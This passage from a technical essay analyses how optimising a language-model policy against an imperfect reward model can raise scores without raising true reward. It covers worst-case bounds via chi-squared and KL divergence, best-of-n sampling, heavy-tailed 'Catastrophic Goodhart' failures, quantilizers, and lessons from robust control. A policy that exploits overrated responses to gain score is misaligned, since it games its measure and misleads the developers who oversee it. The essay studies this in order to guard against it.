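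Sims also objects to what people put in the set. The monetary studies Sims criticises allowed for errors in the coefficients of a simplified model but left out larger uncertainties, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and how likely a deflationary spiral is. Sims fears that readers will be "misled by the rhetoric of robustness" into neglecting such questions. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds can lead to the same mistake. It is convenient to build, and taking its minimum sounds like planning for the worst, but its members all learn from the same judges.

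Sims does see worst-case calculations as a useful way to examine one's beliefs. Hansen and Sargent similarly recommend varying the penalties and looking at the resulting worst-case distributions. In the release example, the developer would ask whether a 29% chance of failure is believable and, if it isn't, raise $\beta$.

### Averaging over models that may all be wrong

A decision maker can fear misspecification without taking the worst case over the structured models. In the theory of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the worst case comes from an axiom called caution, under which the decision maker chooses a sure result over an uncertain action unless the evaluations based on every structured model favour the action. Without this axiom, their theory also allows less extreme ways of combining the evaluations, including a Bayesian average.

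One version has two penalties. Let $V_q$ be the value of an action under model $q$ after the adversary has changed that model's predictions at a price of $\beta$, and let $\mu(q)$ be the prior probability of $q$. The overall value is

$$V = -\xi\log\sum_{q}\mu(q)\,e^{-V_q/\xi}.$$

A low $\xi$ expresses distrust of the prior, and a low $\beta$ expresses distrust of the models. With equal prior probabilities, the value of releasing the optimised policy in the example is:

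| | Trusts each model ($\beta$ very large) | Doubts each model ($\beta = 10$) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the prior ($\xi$ very large) | 9.55 | 7.51 |
| Doubts the prior ($\xi = 10$) | 9.55 | 7.48 |
| Worst case over models ($\xi$ towards 0) | 9.40 | 6.77 |

The left column corresponds to the ensemble rules: the mean, the entropic formula and the minimum. Releasing is the better choice in all three rows of that column, but the reference policy, worth 8, is better in every row of the right column. The decision here depends on whether the developer doubts the models, and very little on how they are combined. The rows would differ more if the ensemble's members disagreed more.

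Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the prior $\mu(q)$ as the probability that $q$ fits the truth best among the structured models, since none of those models is correct. Enough data will usually identify the best-fitting model, which removes the uncertainty that $\xi$ governs but leaves the doubt that $\beta$ expresses. A developer who became certain that the 2% model fits best would still value releasing at 6.77 instead of 9.4, and would still keep the reference policy.

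## How much reward error of unknown form can an optimised policy withstand?

Developers can treat a reward model's error the way control engineers treat unmodelled dynamics, by bounding its size and assuming nothing about its form. They would naturally measure the error on the reference policy's responses, since the data come from that policy. The uncertainty set then contains every possible true reward consistent with the bound, and a worst-case guarantee must hold for all of them.

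### How far optimisation can magnify an error

Take a single prompt and let $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates response $y$. Only differences in reward matter, so we can add a constant to the scores that makes the average of $e$ under the reference policy zero. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square size of $e$ under the same policy. When optimisation changes the policy to $\pi$, part of the rise in score may not be a rise in true reward. This hidden loss is

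$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)e\Big],$$

where the last step uses the zero average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product never exceeds the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

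$\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference. Its square root acts like a gain in control theory, since it is the most that the change of policy can amplify an error of unknown form. The small-gain theorem also multiplies two sizes and ignores form, but it applies to a feedback loop, where the signal circulates repeatedly. Here the error passes through only once, so it causes a bounded loss instead of instability.

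The bound is exact when $e$ is proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1$, that is, when the reward model overrates responses in proportion to the fraction by which optimisation raises their probability.

For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula. Rank the reference policy's responses by score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score lower than a given one. The highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$ in $u$, so if there are no ties,

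$$\chi^2 = \int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du - 1 = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}-1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution under the reference policy and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The guarantee is the average gain in score minus the largest possible hidden loss:

| Draws $n$ | Gain in score | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
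| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | 1.68 | 0.67 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 22.6 | 6.78 | none |

The guarantee is highest at about $n = 17$ draws and falls to zero at about 160. The score keeps rising, but no faster than $\log n$, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows like $\sqrt{n/2}$.

The worst case at 1,024 draws is a reward model that is nearly right about the lowest-scoring 99% of responses and overrates the top thousandth by about 8.5 on average. If the error were independent normal noise of the same overall size, the hidden loss would be 0.29. Most of the gap between that and the worst-case loss of 6.78 comes from not knowing what form the error takes.

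A better method can't avoid most of that loss. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study every method that draws responses from a reference policy and sees their scores and probabilities. They measure how well the reference policy covers a comparison policy by $C = 1+\chi^2$. They prove that, for any such method and any limit on $C$ of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with error $\varepsilon$ and a comparison policy within the limit such that the method falls short of the comparison policy by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $C = 100$, the shortfall is at least 0.75.

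### When a limit on KL divergence is enough

Most developers limit the KL divergence, which gives a guarantee only with a further assumption about rare errors. Suppose large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, in the sense that $\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{te}] \le t^2\varepsilon^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Since the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average,

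$$t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\Big(e^{te}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\Big)\Big] \le \log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{te}] \le \frac{t^2\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\varepsilon$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

For best-of-1,024, the KL divergence is at most 5.93, so the hidden loss is at most 1.03 and the guaranteed gain is 2.2. The assumption rules out the error that caused the earlier damage, because a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.3 exceeds 1 only about once in 2,300 responses and practically never reaches 8.5.

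A measured root-mean-square error of 0.3 does not justify this assumption. If scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, no error exceeds 1, but that range alone does not justify using a standard deviation below 1 in the bound.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly a KL limit can fail when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by more than $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$. A policy could copy the reference policy 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give a response overrated by more than 10,000, which the reference policy produces once in a trillion attempts. Its average score would rise by at least 10 even if those responses were no better than usual, yet its KL divergence would be only 0.02. The KL divergence is small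 because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two policies. The overrated responses are a billion times more likely under the new policy, but the logarithm of a billion is only 21. The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is about a million.

Moving to still rarer responses makes the KL divergence arbitrarily small. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any heavy-tailed reward, some policies have arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily little divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward of such policies stays close to the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues name this failure after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

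Kwa and colleagues' positive result needs stronger conditions. If the true reward has no upper limit, and both it and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other, then the optimised policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They concede that independence seems to fail in practice. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on length, which also affects quality.

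They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. A search for token sequences with very high scores found none that would make the trick work. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are mildly reassuring about two small models from before 2025. However, the tests measured scores rather than errors, and 16,000 samples contain little information about errors rarer than one in 10,000.

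Heavy-tailed reward error also does not guarantee disaster. The bad policies exist, but training might not find them, and capping the reward removes them.

### The penalty as an adversary

Setting $t=1/\tau$ in the same inequality gives a guarantee for the usual training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL} - \tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{e/\tau}\big].$$

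When $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{e/\tau}]\le 1$, the last term is zero or raises the lower bound, so the penalised score is itself a lower bound on the true reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive this condition and show that it describes all the changes an imaginary opponent can make to the rewards. The developer's choice of $\tau$ therefore also determines the uncertainty set.

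The opponent's best move against a policy is to subtract $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each response, which lowers the reward of responses that optimisation has made more common and raises the reward of those it has made rarer. Suppose two responses have scores of 1.1 and 0.8 and the reference policy chooses each half the time. With $\tau=1$, the optimal policy chooses the better one 57% of the time, and the opponent lowers its reward by 0.14 and raises the other's by 0.16, making both 0.96. With $\tau=0.1$, the policy chooses the better one 95% of the time, and the opponent can lower its reward by only 0.06. In both cases the two altered rewards are equal, so choosing either response more often would not increase the expected reward. The stronger penalty ($\tau=1$) protects against a larger error, but it guarantees a value of 0.96 instead of 1.04.

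Weakening the penalty also makes the guarantee more sensitive to reward error. In the earlier case of a model that overrates one response in 100,000 by 1, the last term lowers the guarantee by 0.02 at $\tau=0.1$ and by 0.42 at $\tau=0.05$. For a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the term is $\varepsilon^2/(2\tau)$, so halving $\tau$ doubles it.

Brekelmans and colleagues extend the analysis to a family of divergences that includes chi-squared. With the chi-squared divergence, the opponent's change is linear in $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of logarithmic. This is the same worst case that made the Cauchy–Schwarz bound exact.

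### Choosing at random among the best

A different safeguard limits the probability ratio directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal of a quantilizer. Instead of taking the action with the highest score, a quantilizer ranks the actions of some base distribution, such as the things a person might plausibly do, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

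$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c].$$

If the base distribution causes some catastrophe once in a million actions, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes it at most once in 10,000. This bound holds whatever the cost function is, and Taylor proves that quantilization gets the most expected utility of any strategy with this guarantee.

With normal scores, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% gains 1.75 standard deviations on average, almost the same as best-of-16. But best-of-16 can make the highest-scoring response 16 times as likely, against 10 times for the quantilizer. Best-of-16 does slightly better when error is measured by its root mean square, since its $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 2.69 and the quantilizer's is $\sqrt{1/q-1}=3$. Which safeguard is better therefore depends on whether the developer knows the average size of the error or its average square.

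The weak points of quantilization are the base distribution and repetition. If ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects, ten times the ordinary harm may be intolerable. And when an agent quantilizes each of several decisions separately, the factors multiply for any harm that depends on the combination. With $q=0.1$ and six decisions, a harmful sequence can become a million times as likely. MIRI lists both problems as unsolved. The second is serious for a language-model agent that takes hundreds of steps, since quantilizing whole sequences instead would mean sampling and ranking complete runs.

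### Replacing KL with chi-squared

If $\chi^2$ controls the hidden loss, it makes sense to penalise $\chi^2$. With $\tfrac12\chi^2$ in place of the KL divergence in the training objective, the optimal policy is

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \max\Big(0,\; 1+\frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\tau}\Big),$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of a response now rises in a straight line with its score, instead of exponentially. If scores span a range of 1 and $\tau=0.1$, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely, whereas the KL penalty allows a factor of about 22,000.

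In the example with normal scores and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the KL-penalised policy shifts the mean score by $m = 1/\tau$, and its divergence is $\chi^2=e^{m^2}-1$. Even with the best $\tau$, it guarantees a gain of only about 0.67. The best policy of the straight-line form guarantees about 0.97, which is the most any policy can guarantee. Best-of-$n$ is a cruder method, but with a well-chosen $n$ of 17 it guarantees 0.96, which is nearly optimal in this example.

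The difficulty with best-of-n is choosing $n$. Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that the method can be optimal if $n$ is well chosen and the reference policy covers good responses evenly, but that it gets worse once $n$ passes a threshold and can't achieve tight guarantees under weaker forms of coverage. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty without any training, by drawing candidates and accepting each with a probability that depends on its score. With the penalty fixed, more draws bring the output closer to the intended policy rather than moving it further from the reference policy. They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an imperfect public reward model and several language models. As $n$ grew, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of InferenceTimePessimism rose and levelled off. The new method's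 accuracy didn't fall because the method stopped favouring higher scores beyond a certain point.

The same penalty works during training. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one line of DPO, replacing $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

They ask whether overoptimisation happens because the data lack the necessary information or because existing algorithms use the data badly, and find that the algorithms cause much of the problem. With $n$ preference comparisons, the policy their method learns falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is larger when the data cover the comparison policy less well. DPO's guarantee instead depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, even if nobody would want that policy.

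Huang and colleagues call the method provably robust to overoptimisation, but the proof covers only parameter error. It assumes that the judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the policy class contains the ideal penalised policy. They note that the second assumption is equivalent to having the true reward in the class of reward models. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound also covers structural error, as long as $\varepsilon$ includes it. Huang and colleagues also say it is unclear how to choose the best penalty strength from data, because the best strength depends on the true rewards of the policies being compared.

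### Who decides how large the error may be?

Every guarantee so far depends on a value of $\varepsilon$ that somebody has to supply. Where a program can check answers, developers can estimate $\varepsilon$ by comparing scores with results, but they can easily miss the errors that matter most. In the worst case for best-of-1,024, the top thousandth of responses contributes 87% of the mean squared error, and a test on 300 random responses would include none of them 74% of the time. The developer would therefore usually conclude that the error was far below 0.3. Afrin and Shihab had a related problem when they tried to certify an ensemble, because the margin for sampling error swamped the estimate.

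A single number also leaves out where errors are likely to be. In the example of a straight line fitted to short answers, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.118. If the average length moves from 0.5 to 1, the upper bound on the hidden loss is 0.52 and the actual loss is 0.25, so the bound is loose but usable. If the average length moves to 3, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ and the actual loss is 6.25.

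It would be more sensible to let the permitted error grow with distance from the data. The fitted line is $1/6+l$, and its error on the training range never exceeds $1/6$. Suppose the developer allows an error of $1/6$ up to $l=1$ and

$$\tfrac16 + k(l-1)$$

beyond it. The guaranteed reward for $l\ge1$ is then

$$\tfrac16 + l - \tfrac16 - k(l-1) = k + (1-k)\,l.$$

This lower bound on reward falls with length for any $k$ above 1, so the cautious choice is $l=1$, the true optimum. If $k$ is below 1, the bound rises with length and the developer picks the longest answer available. At $k=0.9$, the lower bound for $l=3$ is 1.2, but the true reward is −3.

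The line's actual error is $1/6+l(l-1)$, so the permitted error covers it only if $k\ge l$. A guarantee that holds up to $l=3$ therefore needs $k\ge 3$. With $k=1.5$ the bound is false for every answer longer than 1.5, but it still leads to the right decision. A worst-case design can work well even if its uncertainty set does not contain the true reward, provided the worst-case reward over the set is low enough in the dangerous direction.

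The training data can't supply $k$. Here are three ways the true reward might continue beyond $l=1$, all of which fit the data equally well:

| True reward beyond $l=1$ | Smallest valid $k$ up to $l=3$ | Reward at $l=1$ | Reward at $l=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling, $2l-l^2$ | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Stays at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises again, $1+(l-1)/2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Stopping at $l=1$ forgoes a reward of 1 if the last row is true, while continuing to $l=3$ reduces the reward by 4 if the first row is true. A developer who can assign probabilities to the rows should therefore stop at $l=1$ unless the last is more than four times as likely as the first.

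The data are more useful if the developer assumes something about how the reward outside the range relates to the reward inside it. For example, the developer could assume that the reward never bends downwards more sharply beyond $l=1$ than it does before. The training scores determine the curvature before $l=1$ well. Under the assumption, that curvature and the reward and slope at $l=1$ imply a reward of at least $2l-l^2$, which gives exactly $k=3$. This value is derived from the data, but it depends on an assumption that can't be tested with them.

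### Hard bounds, soft bounds and the size of undermodelling

Control engineers had this argument around 1990. Robust design methods needed a bound on the model's error at every frequency, and the people who fitted models to measurements could not provide one. Gevers complains in *Connecting identification and robust control* that designers treated the model error as "god-given".

Some researchers wanted hard bounds, limits that the noise and the missing dynamics never exceed. Others preferred soft bounds, which describe both by probability distributions and hold with, say, 99% probability. Goodwin and colleagues, who favour soft bounds, object that a hard bound must be wide enough for the rarest outlier and that using it means assuming the outlier could happen all the time, which makes the resulting error bounds far too wide. They also find it odd to describe noise statistically when the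 model is right but not when it is wrong. Gevers expected the debate to prove "a non-issue", since engineers could put a high-probability bound into the usual stability condition and accept slightly less than certainty in return for better performance.

Their own method estimates the size of the missing dynamics from the same data used to fit the model. They write the true plant as the fitted form plus a remainder,

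$$G_T(q) = G(q,\theta) + \sum_{k\ge1}\eta_k\,q^{-k},$$

where $q^{-k}$ delays the input by $k$ time steps. The coefficients $\eta_k$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $\alpha\lambda^k$. After fitting $\theta$ by least squares, they take the part of the data that the fitted model can't explain and find the values of $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and the noise variance that make it most probable. Substituting these values into a formula for the total error gives one term for undermodelling and another for noise, at every frequency.

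The method estimates two numbers that describe the remainder, rather than the remainder itself. As Goodwin, Gevers and Ninness put it in *Optimal Model Order Selection and Estimation of Model Uncertainty*, estimating all the coefficients would amount to "modelling the unmodelled dynamics" and would only produce a bigger model with the same problem.

In simulations with 50 noisy samples from a second-order plant and a model with misplaced poles, the error bars matched the actual errors well. They were still informative when the plant also had an unmodelled two-second delay. The size parameter $\alpha$ is hard to estimate accurately, though. In 800 trials with 1,000 samples each and a true $\alpha$ of 1, the estimates averaged 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.83, even though the simulated plants followed the assumed distribution exactly.

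The estimates also help choose a model. A more complex model has less undermodelling but more error from noise, so with limited data the best model is typically simpler than the true system. In one simulation, tripling the noise made even simpler models best. A developer of reward models might likewise accept some structural error to reduce parameter error, at least if the policy stays close to the data.

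These results depend on the assumption that the remainder is statistically similar everywhere. In the model above, its expected size is the same at every frequency and its values at neighbouring frequencies are related, so errors at tested frequencies give information about errors at the others. Goodwin and colleagues regard the exact form of the distribution as unimportant and stability of the missing part as the main requirement, which is reasonable for many physical plants. The straight-line reward model badly violates the assumption of statistical similarity. Its root-mean-square structural error is 0.075 on evenly spread training lengths, but at $l=3$ it is wrong by 6.17, more than 80 times as much.

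They also assume that the input does not depend on the noise, which rules out data collected while a feedback controller is running. In a noise-free example from Gevers, a first-order model of a second-order plant led to a controller with a gain of 4.5, and the loop was stable. But the controller changed the input, multiplying the ratio of its high-frequency part to its low-frequency part by 9.4. A model refitted to the new data led to a gain of 25.7, which made the loop unstable. The best-in-class model had changed because the controller had changed the data. The best-in-class reward model changes for the same reason when developers refit it to the outputs of an optimised policy.

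### What caution costs

Setting $\varepsilon$ too high is safe but gives up true reward. Suppose the error in the best-of-n example is ordinary noise with $\varepsilon=0.3$. A developer who knew this could draw 1,024 responses and gain 2.96 in true reward. A developer who knew only the size of the error would stop at 17 draws and gain 1.63, and one who doubled that size to be safe would stop at about 5 draws and gain 1.06.

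If the error is large enough, no optimised policy passes the test. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies to the score as well as to the error, so the gain in score is at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores under the reference policy. If $\varepsilon\ge s$, no change of policy is guaranteed to improve the true reward, because the uncertainty set includes a true reward that is the same for every response. The same limit applies in control theory at a relative error of 100%.

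The guarantee is most restrictive for the tasks on which improvement would be most valuable. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer is worth 1. A policy that always gives a correct answer has $\sqrt{\chi^2}=31.6$, so the guarantee requires the reward error $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.03. The bound doesn't distinguish rare answers that are excellent from rare answers that are overrated. A reliable automatic check brings $\varepsilon$ close to zero and removes the problem, which is one reason to optimise harder on mathematics and code than on essays.

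Developers can recover some of the lost performance by collecting fresh labels. Suppose a KL-penalised policy raises the average score by 3 in one step, with normally distributed scores and $\varepsilon=0.3$. The possible hidden loss is $0.3\sqrt{e^9-1}$, or 27. If the developer instead takes six steps of 0.5 and refits the reward model to the current policy's outputs before each one, the possible loss per step is $0.3\sqrt{e^{0.25}-1}=0.16$. That adds up to 0.96 over the six steps, which leaves a guaranteed gain of about 2.

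That calculation assumes that every refitted model is again accurate to within 0.3 on the new outputs and that the scores stay as spread out as before. Gevers similarly advises collecting data from a plant under conditions close to those in which the model will be used. New labels cost money, and Huang and colleagues consider collecting them impractical in many settings. New labels also don't correct faults that the judges can't see, and these faults can add to the true $\varepsilon$ at every step.
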